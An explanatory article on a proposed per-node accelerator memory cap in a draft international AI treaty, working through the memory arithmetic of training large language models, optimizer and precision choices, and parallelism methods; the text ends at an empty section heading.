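# Per-node memory caps and the cost of training very large AI models

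## What a per-node memory cap is and where the proposal came from

A per-node memory cap limits the total accelerator memory that a group of AI chips at one site may hold before its owner must register the group and accept monitoring. Robi Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cap of 1,280 gigabytes in April 2026. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Rahman proposed the cap as an amendment to a draft international agreement that colleagues of his had published the previous November. He estimates that with the cap, anyone training a very large model on unregistered hardware would need about five times as many sites as without it.

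### Chips, memory and compute

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known families are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The standard reference point in this debate is the NVIDIA H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips packaged beside the processor. An accelerator can read it much faster than it can read host memory, the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processor.

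A cluster is a set of accelerators that work together over a network, and it can be anything from a couple of servers to a data centre with more than 100,000 chips. A node, in discussions of memory caps, is a self-contained group of accelerators at one site with fast links inside it. It may work alone or belong to a larger network spread over many places. (Engineers often use the word for a single server. A node in the present sense can contain several.)

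FLOP stands for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that neural networks consist of. The training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP in its training run. Hardware has a rate instead, in FLOP per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion of them each second. A rule of thumb gives the total for a run:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute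 Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that compute by 6N gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

The formula also shows why limiting memory has a different effect from limiting compute. A memory limit constrains N, because the parameters, and the values that training attaches to each of them, have to fit somewhere the chips can access. It does not limit D. A developer who is short of memory can still use an enormous amount of compute by training a small model on more and more text, although past some point much of that compute improves the model very little.

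### Why regulators look at clusters

Rules for powerful AI models tend to use training compute as their trigger. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to developers who train above 10^26. Outsiders can't directly observe how much training compute a developer has used, but hardware is much easier to see. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should restrain training rather than wait until they have to police use, and points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Data centres on the training scale use so much power and land that satellite images and monitoring of the power grid reveal them. An authority that knows where the large clusters are therefore knows where a large training run could happen, and can send inspectors or install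 monitoring before it starts.

Below that scale, data centres quickly become harder to find. The MIRI agreement's drafters think that those with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that below 100 it "may start to become quite difficult". Any cluster threshold is therefore a compromise, since it has to be low enough to limit what clusters below it could do but high enough that inspectors could find those above it.

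Computing rate was the obvious unit for such a threshold, since rate multiplied by time gives total compute. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. According to Rahman, every cluster threshold proposed or enacted before his amendment defined size by compute alone.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

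Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI development from advancing toward artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist yet, and they describe their numerical thresholds as best guesses that would need further study.

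The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the drafters' count between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. The drafters set the limit low partly because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of compute.

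The hardware rules exist to make the training rules verifiable. A group of chips above a certain size is a "covered chip cluster", and each government would have 120 days to locate all such clusters on its territory and consolidate them in declared facilities open to inspection. It would also have to provide a register of their location, type and quantity, and renew it at least every 90 days. In the original text, a cluster was covered if its computing rate exceeded 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rate of a single H100, given in the text as 990 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold was 15,840 TFLOP/s.

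Scher and colleagues give several reasons for choosing sixteen. That many H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not cross the line by accident. The number also fits the training thresholds. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 runs at about twice its 16-bit rate, and if the chips spend half their capacity on useful work, sixteen of them reach the prohibited level after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

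or two years. They reach the monitored level of 10^22 in about a week. On the same assumptions a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B would occupy them for some 76 years.

This definition did not include memory. The commentary treats high-bandwidth memory as important in training, but less so than the number of operations per second. An online discussion of the report included a calculation that the largest training runs of the day would take nearly 2,000 years on a cluster of this kind. One comment added that memory constraints would make frontier training impossible on such a cluster anyway.

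That comment is about right for a single cluster of sixteen H100s. They have 1,280 GB of memory in total, and Rahman calculates that the largest model they could hold for training has roughly 91 billion parameters, less than a quarter of the size of Llama 3.1-405B. But the original definition did not limit memory to 1,280 GB, because chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their computing rate. Fifty of NVIDIA's older 80 GB A100 chips have a combined computing rate of 15.76 H100-equivalents, just under the threshold, and 4,000 GB of memory.

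The comment also assumes that the cluster works alone. Several small nodes can train one model together over ordinary internet connections, and the drafters had tried to account for this. They treated chips as one cluster if the chips were in the same place, if the links between their servers carried more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they were "networked to perform workloads together". They meant the 25-gigabit threshold to be higher than nearly any connection outside a data centre but lower than what AI training normally needs. Newer methods such as DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) need far less, because copies of a model train separately for many steps before they exchange compressed updates. Rahman writes that DiLoCo works in theory with less than 100 megabits per second, which is 1/250 of the drafters' threshold.

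Joint training over slow links would still have been illegal, since the clause about workloads applies at any speed. But Rahman worried about enforcement, because an inspector who found one small node, lawful by itself, might be unable to prove that it belonged to anything larger.

### The amendment of April 2026

Rahman announced his change in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post dated 9 April. It adds three words and one sentence to the definition. A covered chip cluster is now any set of chips with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", and the added sentence fixes the memory of sixteen H100s at 1,280 GB. That sentence does real work, because the H100-equivalent is a unit of computing rate and has no meaning for memory until someone supplies a number. The two tests are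 alternatives, so a node that passes either line must register. (The post speaks of high-bandwidth memory where the treaty text has "accelerator memory", a difference that matters for some machines.)

The owner of the fifty A100s would now have to register them or keep no more than sixteen at one site, which would cut the site's computing rate and memory to about a third of what they were. In Rahman's paper, the largest model that fits on one unregistered node shrinks by a similar proportion, from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

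This happens to put the memory limit close to the threshold for banned training. A common rule of thumb for compute-efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model of 91 billion parameters at that ratio takes 6 × (91 × 10^9) × (1.82 × 10^12) FLOP, which is almost exactly 10^24. To go far beyond the prohibited level, a developer with such nodes would have to overtrain a model of that size or split a bigger one across several nodes, and either choice carries a penalty. Rahman's stated reason for 1,280 GB is simpler: it matches the memory of the chips already used to define the compute threshold.

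The same post contains the main claim, which is that the cap "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training frontier-scale models on distributed hardware and requires five times as many nodes. Both numbers are predictions from a simulation Rahman built, which extrapolates from published training experiments to scales nobody has attempted. His full paper followed in May 2026. It keeps the factor of about five, adding that it applies at equal model quality, but puts the extra cost of a 10^25 FLOP model at roughly 50%. The cost estimate seems less settled than the node estimate.

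More nodes require more purchases, premises and staff, and Rahman expects this to give informants, auditors and inspectors more to find. He does not claim that the cap makes evasion impossible.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the paper and Barnett's among six from its governance team at a workshop on technical AI governance, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul that July. Barnett is more cautious about the idea than the April post, which had said that the change closes the loophole. He thinks a memory limit for unmonitored clusters "might be sufficient" if distributed training becomes a threat. If it is not, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, though this would require more intrusive tracking. Barnett also helped draft the agreement, and the amendment, the estimate behind it and this endorsement all come from one institute.

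Anyone who looks up the proposal should check which copy of the treaty they have, because the texts in circulation differ:

- The full report by Scher and colleagues had the memory clause by May 2026. The same version lowers the H100-equivalent from 990 to 989 TFLOP/s, which moves the compute line by a tenth of a percent. The older remark that memory matters less than operations per second is still in its commentary, a few lines above a new one explaining that the memory limit is there to prevent illicit distributed training.
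- For the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Scher and colleagues printed only the main text. It gives the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the definitions are in appendices to the full report.
- MIRI's president Nate Soares and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, carries a treaty text of its own. In a copy from June 2026 the definition still rested on computing rate alone.

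### Three meanings of "memory limit"

People use the phrase "memory limit" for three quite different policies, and evidence about one of them often has little bearing on the others.

Rahman's proposal would require the owner of a group of chips to register once the chips' combined memory passes a set amount. A company could still run a cluster with a thousand times 1,280 GB, provided that the cluster is in a declared facility and the company accepts monitoring. The draft forbids holding more than the set amount outside this system.

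Governments can block the sale or export of HBM, or of accelerators that carry a lot of it, to certain buyers, whatever those buyers intend to build. Export controls on China already cover HBM. *The H20 Problem*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, mentions it among the restricted components that Huawei stockpiled before the controls took effect. Sales restrictions limit how much memory a country or company can obtain, regardless of how it later divides the chips among sites.

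A technical limit would be built into the hardware and would prevent a chip from using more than a certain amount of memory, or from using it above a certain speed. The draft agreement has such a provision, separate from the amendment. In declared facilities, where inspectors already know about the chips, the coalition's technical body could restrict memory bandwidth, which is how fast data moves in and out of memory. This would help inspectors tell the permitted running of finished models from prohibited training. The per-node cap is aimed at chips that inspectors do not know about, and it does not alter the hardware.

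## What takes up memory when a model is trained

The size of model that fits under a limit of 1,280 GB depends on how many bytes each parameter takes up during training. A finished model stored in 16-bit numbers needs two bytes per parameter. Training the same model takes about eight times as much memory, because the chips also have to hold several other values for every parameter, plus the intermediate results of their calculations.

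### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows for every parameter how a small change would affect the error. Finally an algorithm known as the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. The most common optimizer, Adam, doesn't apply the latest gradient $g_t$ directly. It maintains two running averages for each parameter:

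$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The first average (the momentum) smooths out noise between batches, and the second (the variance) tracks how large the gradient usually is. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second so parameters with large gradients aren't changed far more than the rest. Each step needs the averages from the step before, so both take up memory for the whole run.

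Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added this up for mixed-precision training, in which chips do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and keep some values in 32 bits. Their count of the bytes per parameter is still the usual starting point:

- 2 for the 16-bit weights that the chips calculate with
- 2 for the 16-bit gradients
- 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weights
- 4 for the momentum
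- 4 for the variance

That makes 16 bytes of model state per parameter, 12 of which belong to the optimizer. The master copy is needed because a 16-bit number has only two or three significant digits. A single training step usually changes a weight too little to affect those digits, so rounding would erase the change. For GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the 16-bit weights take 3 GB and the full model state takes 24 GB.

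Checkpoint sizes from real runs are consistent with the count. In Foreman (2026), *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk on training at Argonne National Laboratory, the checkpoints (saved copies from which a run can restart) contain the master weights and both averages but no gradients, so they should take 12 bytes per parameter. The checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model was 232 GB, or 11.6 bytes per parameter. Foreman also gives the same total of 16 bytes per parameter for training entirely in 32-bit numbers: 4 for weights, 4 for gradients and 8 for the averages. Moving to 16-bit arithmetic made training faster but did not reduce the memory needed for model state, because the master copy took up the memory freed by the smaller weights and gradients.

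### Activations

Activations are the results that each layer computes on the way forward and that the backward pass needs again. Their size depends on how much text the chips process at once as well as on the model. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for the standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models. One layer needs, in bytes,

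$$sbh\left(34 + 5\,\frac{as}{h}\right)$$

where s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences in the batch, h is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and a is the number of attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another. The product sbh is the count of numbers that enter the layer. The 34 is the sum of 11 for the attention block, 19 for the feed-forward block that follows it and 4 for two normalization steps. The other term comes from attention alone. Each head compares every token with every other, which produces a table of s × s values, and the chips store the table (2 bytes per value), a version of it with some values randomly deleted (2 bytes) and a record of the deletions (1 byte).

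Total activation memory is the per-layer amount times the number of layers, so it grows in proportion to batch size and the number of layers, and more than proportionally with sequence length. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers, 96 heads and h = 12,288. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 275 GB, a tenth of the 2,800 GB of model state. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, it gives about 3,400 GB, more than the model state.

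Current software avoids most of that growth. FlashAttention, the usual implementation of attention, computes the table in small tiles and recomputes it during the backward pass, so the chips never store the whole table (Ding, Ma and colleagues, *Full-Stack FP4*, 2026). This leaves only the 34, and the two figures for GPT-3 fall to 82 GB and 329 GB. Developers can reduce activation memory much further by recomputing more of the activations, but this makes training slower.

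Some memory is also lost to overhead. Rajbhandari and colleagues point to temporary buffers, which can take 6 GB for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, and to fragmentation, which leaves free memory in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, their runs failed with over 30% of memory still free.

### The memory floor

The model state sets a minimum number of nodes for one replica, meaning one full copy of the model in training:

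$$\text{nodes per replica} = \left\lceil \frac{B \times N}{M} \right\rceil$$

B is the number of bytes per parameter, N the number of parameters and M the memory of one node. The brackets mean rounding up, because a developer can't use a fraction of a node.

At 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1-405B has 6.48 TB of model state, enough to fill 81 chips of 80 GB each. With each node capped at 1,280 GB, one replica needs six nodes. The fifty-A100 node that fell outside the original treaty definition has 4,000 GB, so one replica would need only two of those. A model with one trillion parameters has 16 TB of state and needs 13 capped nodes or four fifty-A100 nodes.

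Activations also take up memory, so these numbers are minimums. The state of the trillion-parameter model completely fills the four large nodes, so an actual run would need a fifth. The 13 capped nodes have 640 GB left over. Korthikanti and colleagues tested a trillion-parameter configuration with 128 layers, and by their formula a single sequence of 2,048 tokens needs 658 GB if the chips store all activations, or 228 GB without the attention tables. Whether 13 nodes are enough therefore depends on which activations the software stores.

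By the same arithmetic, a model that has to fit on a single capped node can have at most 80 billion parameters. Rahman's figure is 91 billion, or about 14 bytes per parameter. Storing the working weights and gradients in 8 bits instead of 16 would be enough to explain the difference. His estimate therefore already seems to include a small saving from lower precision, and much larger savings are possible.

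### Smaller numbers

The arithmetic itself has moved from 16 bits to 8 and is now moving to 4. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support a format called NVFP4, in which each value has 4 bits and can take only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6. Each block of 16 values also shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per value. Calculations in this format run four to six times as fast as in 16 bits, depending on the chip.

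Memory needs don't fall by a similar factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this format. The quality was close to that of an 8-bit run, with a score of 62.58% against 62.62% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and a training error (the loss) that ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. But the researchers kept the master weights, the gradients and both running averages in 32 bits, which takes 16 bytes per parameter before any 4-bit copy is counted. Ding and colleagues tested four transformer layers on a single GPU and found that NVIDIA's 4-bit software needed 16.7 GB at its peak, compared with 16.3 GB for ordinary 16-bit training.

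To shrink model state, developers have to compress what the optimizer stores. DeepSeek's engineers did this cautiously when they trained DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), they stored both of Adam's averages in 16 bits but kept the master weights and gradients in 32. Adding one byte for the 8-bit working weights gives about 13 bytes per parameter. The engineers saw no drop in quality from the smaller averages, and in tests on two smaller models, training loss with the full 8-bit method stayed within 0.25% of that with 16-bit training.

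FP8-LM reduces memory use much further. According to the survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), it needs 6 bytes per parameter: 2 for the master weights, 1 for the gradients, 1 for the momentum and 2 for the variance.

The variance gets the extra byte because it is the hardest part to compress. Adam divides by its square root, so if a small value rounds down to zero, the step for that parameter becomes very large. Ding and colleagues store the variance in about 5 bits. They take the square root first, subtract the average of each block, and mix the values within small groups so that no single one dominates the scale. They compress the momentum to a similar size and replace the 32-bit master copy with a 16-bit one. If the gradients are also in 16 bits, the model state takes a little over 5 bytes per parameter. Peak memory in their tests, including activations, fell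 by 38% to 42%.

Ding and colleagues have less evidence on quality. Their 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 64 billion tokens, ended with a loss 0.84% higher than the same model trained in 16 bits and was 0.1 percentage points less accurate on average. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older chips for that run, and they say it doesn't show what would happen with larger models or longer training. Longer training is a particular concern because of a result in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* by Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4-bit arithmetic, and after more than 300 billion tokens the run diverged, meaning that the loss stopped falling and rose sharply. When they kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, they trained the same model on a trillion tokens and finished within 1.2% of the 16-bit loss. Ding and colleagues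 also used 4-bit arithmetic in every layer, but their run ended long before the point at which this one diverged.

### Optimizers with one running average

Another way to save memory is to replace Adam with an optimizer that doesn't need the variance. The leading candidate is Muon, which keeps only a running average of the gradient. For each weight matrix, it rescales this average so that the update is equally strong in every direction, and this does the job that the variance does in Adam. The model state falls from 16 bytes per parameter to about 12. (The saving is slightly smaller in practice, because developers still use Adam for some parameters, such as those that translate tokens into numbers.)

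Muon's average is also easier to compress, since nothing gets divided by it. Gupta, Celente and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States*, stored it in 8 bits using plain linear rounding, which makes Adam diverge. In models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, the optimizer's averages took up to 62% less memory than with ordinary Muon, and the loss was the same to within random variation (2.346 against 2.345 for the largest model). Also compressing the averages for the parameters that still used Adam raised the saving to 75%, but increased the loss by up to 0.5%. With one byte for the average, the model state is about 9 bytes per parameter.

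The losses become visible at 4 bits. *MuonQ* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that simple 4-bit rounding cut a GPT-2 Medium model's mean score on seven tests from 42.6 to 39.5. Its method separates out the strongest directions in the stored average before rounding. This recovers most of the drop, bringing the score to 41.7, and shrinks the stored average by a factor of up to 7.3. The paper tests the method only on small models, and going from 8 bits to 4 saves only half a byte per parameter.

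Developers of very large models have already adopted Muon, mainly because models trained with it learn more from the same compute. DeepSeek used it for most parts of DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). In Foreman's tests, however, training with Muon processed 37% fewer tokens per second than training with Adam, and one long Muon run with a 2-billion-parameter model diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens.

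### Mixture-of-experts models

Everything so far assumes a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many of the largest recent models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, a well-known early example, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the model needs as much compute as a 13-billion-parameter model but as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one, because the router may send the next token to any of the experts.

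In the formula C = 6ND, N then counts only the active parameters, while the memory floor still depends on all parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. This gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B. At 16 bytes per parameter, its model state would be 25.6 TB, four times that of the Llama model, and one replica would fill 20 capped nodes. The Muon optimizer would reduce this to about 15 nodes. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would need the same compute per token, but its model state would fit on a single capped node.

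It would also be a much weaker model. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts models trained on the same number of tokens. The total number of parameters predicted their loss far better than the number of active parameters did (0.926 versus 0.641, where 1 is a perfect fit). The idle experts evidently contribute a lot, and a memory cap makes them expensive to train.

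Under a memory cap, a developer with room for 80 billion parameters might still choose to divide them among experts rather than train a dense model. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) presents evidence that a mixture of experts can beat a dense model with the same memory or the same total number of parameters. This is probably because a mixture of experts needs fewer operations per token, so the same amount of compute can train it on more text.

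### What a fixed number of gigabytes allows

The table applies the memory floor to the methods above, with nodes of 1,280 GB and no allowance for activations.

| Method | Bytes per parameter | Largest model on one node | Nodes for 405 billion parameters | Nodes for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, mixed precision | 16 | 80 billion | 6 | 13 |
| Adam as in DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 98 billion | 5 | 11 |
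| Muon, 32-bit average | 12 | 107 billion | 4 | 10 |
| Muon, 8-bit average | 9 | 142 billion | 3 | 8 |
| FP8-LM | 6 | 213 billion | 2 | 5 |
| Ding and colleagues | about 5.3 | about 240 billion | 2 | 5 |

The upper rows are more reliable than the lower ones. DeepSeek has used 16-bit averages and Muon in full-scale production runs, whereas the last row is based on a single model with 3 billion parameters. But a developer trying to get around a cap could accept a loss of 1% to cut the number of nodes per replica by two-thirds.

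A rule written in gigabytes thus permits larger models as methods improve, without anyone amending it. The compute that such models can put to good use grows faster still. With 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute is 120N², so a model 2.7 times as large calls for about seven times the compute. Going from 16 bytes to 6 raises the compute-efficient run for a one-node model from 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the draft treaty's ban at 10^24, to 5.5 × 10^24. (A lone node would need many years for that, so the larger model matters mostly to someone who has many nodes working together.)

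Regulators could lower the memory limit as training comes to need fewer bytes per parameter. If training takes 6 bytes per parameter, they would have to set the limit at 480 GB to keep the largest model that one node can train at 80 billion parameters. Six H100s at one site would then reach the memory limit, while the compute limit would still allow sixteen.

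## How a large data centre trains a model when each chip has little memory

No accelerator comes close to holding the 6.48 TB of model state that Llama 3.1-405B needs in training, so developers always split large models across many chips. Links inside a data centre are fast enough for each chip to store a small part of the model and receive the rest from the others as needed. If the chips have less memory, developers can split the model more finely, which makes training somewhat slower but usually doesn't require many more chips.

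### Compute usually decides the number of chips

A developer needs enough chips to finish the calculations in the time available, and enough to store the model state. The number of chips is the larger of these two requirements:

$$\text{chips} = \max\left(\frac{C}{R \times U \times T},\ \frac{B \times N}{M}\right)$$

As before, C is the training compute, B is the number of bytes per parameter and N is the number of parameters. M is now the memory of one chip, R is the chip's peak rate and T is the length of the run. U is the utilization, the share of the peak rate that goes into the 6ND operations that training strictly requires.

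*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training of Llama 3.1-405B in unusual detail. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, and in the main phase each chip sustained about 400 TFLOP/s, a utilization of 41%. At that rate, the whole run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 67 days. Together the chips have 1.3 petabytes of memory, about 200 times the model state, which would fit on 81 of them. If each chip had half as much memory, the model state would need 162 chips, but the run would still need all 16,384 for compute.

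As a model grows, the compute needed to train it increases faster than the memory needed. Suppose a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter for 90 days, using H100s that each run at 400 TFLOP/s. For a model with 5 billion parameters, one chip provides about enough memory and compute. A model ten times as large needs ten times as much memory but a hundred times as much compute.

The margin between the chips needed for compute and for memory is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. At 16 bytes per parameter, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would fill the memory of 320 chips with 80 GB each, while training it in 90 days would take about 3,100 chips. Compute still needs about ten times as many chips as memory does, instead of 200 times.

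A cluster can have enough memory to hold a model but too little computing power to train it in a reasonable time. In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that the state of a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs with 16 GB each. They didn't try to train one, because the same GPUs would have needed more than a year. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run planned for 1,024 H200s, which have about 140 GB each. These had enough memory but turned out slower than expected, so the developers raised the number to 1,536 to complete the planned compute on schedule.

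Memory matters far more to a developer who has barely enough chips to hold the model. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) simulated training on 512 GPUs, varying the memory per GPU from 80 GB upwards. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, more memory made training 4.9 times as fast. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model has 28.8 TB of state, and 512 chips of 80 GB hold only 41 TB. A developer with so few chips would also need many years to train the model, so this case is unusual in a data centre.

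### Sharing the model state between replicas

In data parallelism, several replicas of the model process different parts of each batch, and the chips then combine their gradients so that every replica makes the same update. The basic version wastes memory, since every replica stores identical weights and optimizer values. ZeRO, the method Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced, removes this duplication in three stages:

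- Stage 1 divides the optimizer's values among the chips. Each chip updates only its own share of the weights and sends the results to the others.
- Stage 2 also divides the gradients, so each chip keeps only those it needs for its share of the update.
- Stage 3 divides the weights as well. Before computing a layer, the chips collect its weights from one another, and afterwards they discard them.

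The state of a model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 64 chips, takes 120 GB per chip without ZeRO. This falls to 31 GB with stage 1, 17 GB with stage 2 and 1.9 GB with stage 3. The first two stages need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, and stage 3 needs 50% more. PyTorch, the most common software for training, offers the same technique under the name fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP).

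Stage 3 depends on fast links because the chips have to fetch weights throughout every step. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) notes that it works poorly on slow networks or with small batches. (A small batch gives the chips too little arithmetic to do while the weights are on their way.)

When the links between chips are fast, adding chips can both increase computing power and free memory on each chip. Rajbhandari and colleagues trained a 60-billion-parameter model on 64 to 400 GPUs, using ZeRO without dividing the weights among replicas. Doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the training speed, because each GPU had less state to store and so had room for a larger batch.

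### Splitting one replica across chips

ZeRO doesn't reduce the activations, which can fill a chip's memory even when its share of the model state is small. Developers therefore usually combine ZeRO with model parallelism, which splits one copy of the model across many chips.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer. Eight chips might each hold an eighth of a matrix, multiply it with the same input, and then combine their partial results. This divides the model state and much of the activation memory on each chip by eight. But the chips have to exchange results in every layer and can't continue until the exchange is complete.

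Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips, called a stage, a different set of layers. A stage passes on only the output of its last layer, so there is little to communicate. The difficulty is idle time, since later stages have nothing to do until the first results arrive, and earlier ones run out of work at the end. To reduce this, developers cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. The ratio of idle time to working time is then

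$$\frac{\text{stages} - 1}{\text{microbatches}}$$

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 15/16, or 94%, so the chips would be idle for almost half of the total time. Meta reduced this by interleaving, which assigns several separate groups of layers to each stage and passes every microbatch through the stages several times. The ratio falls in proportion to the number of groups. With eight groups per stage it would be 12%, although interleaving also increases communication.

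A deeper pipeline leaves each chip with fewer weights, but it does little to reduce the memory needed for activations. The first stage has to start about as many microbatches as there are stages before it can finish any of them, and it stores activations for all of them. Doubling the number of stages halves the layers on each chip but roughly doubles the number of microbatches whose activations the first stage has to store.

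Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. It puts different experts on different chips and sends the previous layer's output to the chip holding the expert that the router chose. This spreads the many idle parameters across chips, but the chips must exchange data in every layer that has experts.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives how much communication each method requires. The last column of the table applies the paper's formulas to Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained with 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 replicas. One training step covers about 16.8 million tokens.

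| Method | What it splits | What it saves on each chip | Numbers received per chip in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with ZeRO | The batch and the model state | Model state | 6.3 billion |
| Tensor parallelism | Matrices within layers | Model state and activations | 59 billion |
| Pipeline parallelism | Groups of layers | Model state | 0.5 billion without interleaving |
| Expert parallelism | Experts | Model state of the experts | None, as the model is dense |

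The 59 billion numbers exchanged for tensor parallelism take up 118 GB in 16-bit format. Each of Meta's servers contains eight H100s joined by very fast NVLink connections, while each chip's link to other servers runs at 400 gigabits per second. Over that slower link, the exchange would take 2.4 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds for the whole training step. The actual traffic is probably higher, because the formula assumes one exchange per layer and a real layer has two. Meta's engineers therefore kept tensor parallelism within a server and used the slower network for pipeline and data parallelism.

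Experiments confirm that too much tensor parallelism leaves chips underused. Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model this way across two servers and got less than 5% of the chips' peak rate. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) reports that, for a 12.1-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs with a standard schedule, utilization was about 46% with 4-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages, but 32% with 8-way tensor parallelism and two stages, even though the shorter pipeline should have had less idle time.

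Developers can avoid tensor parallelism when each chip has more memory. The developers of A.X K1 used 16 pipeline stages and 8-way expert parallelism on their H200s, and *A.X K1 Technical Report* explains that they had enough memory to do without tensor parallelism.

### Recomputing activations

Developers can also save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them during the backward pass. With full recomputation, the chips keep only the input to each layer, which takes up 2 of the 34 bytes left in the activation formula with FlashAttention. The forward pass accounts for about two of the six operations per parameter and token, so running it twice increases the arithmetic by one third.

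This is normally the upper limit, because chips can recompute some layers and store the activations of others. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much recomputation slows the training of a large model. A 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model fitted into memory in 8-bit format only if the chips recomputed all the expert layers. A 4-bit format freed enough memory to avoid this recomputation, and speed rose by 13%, from 1,156 to 1,302 tokens per second per chip. The gain also reflects any time that the change of format itself added or saved.

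Using smaller microbatches is another option, and it need not slow training. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) compared ways to train a 30-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 A100s. Utilization ranged from 47% to 62%, and the best layout had one sequence per microbatch, four pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism. Several layouts with four sequences per microbatch ran out of memory. Those that fit needed more tensor parallelism and were slower than the best layout.

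### Llama 3.1-405B with half the memory

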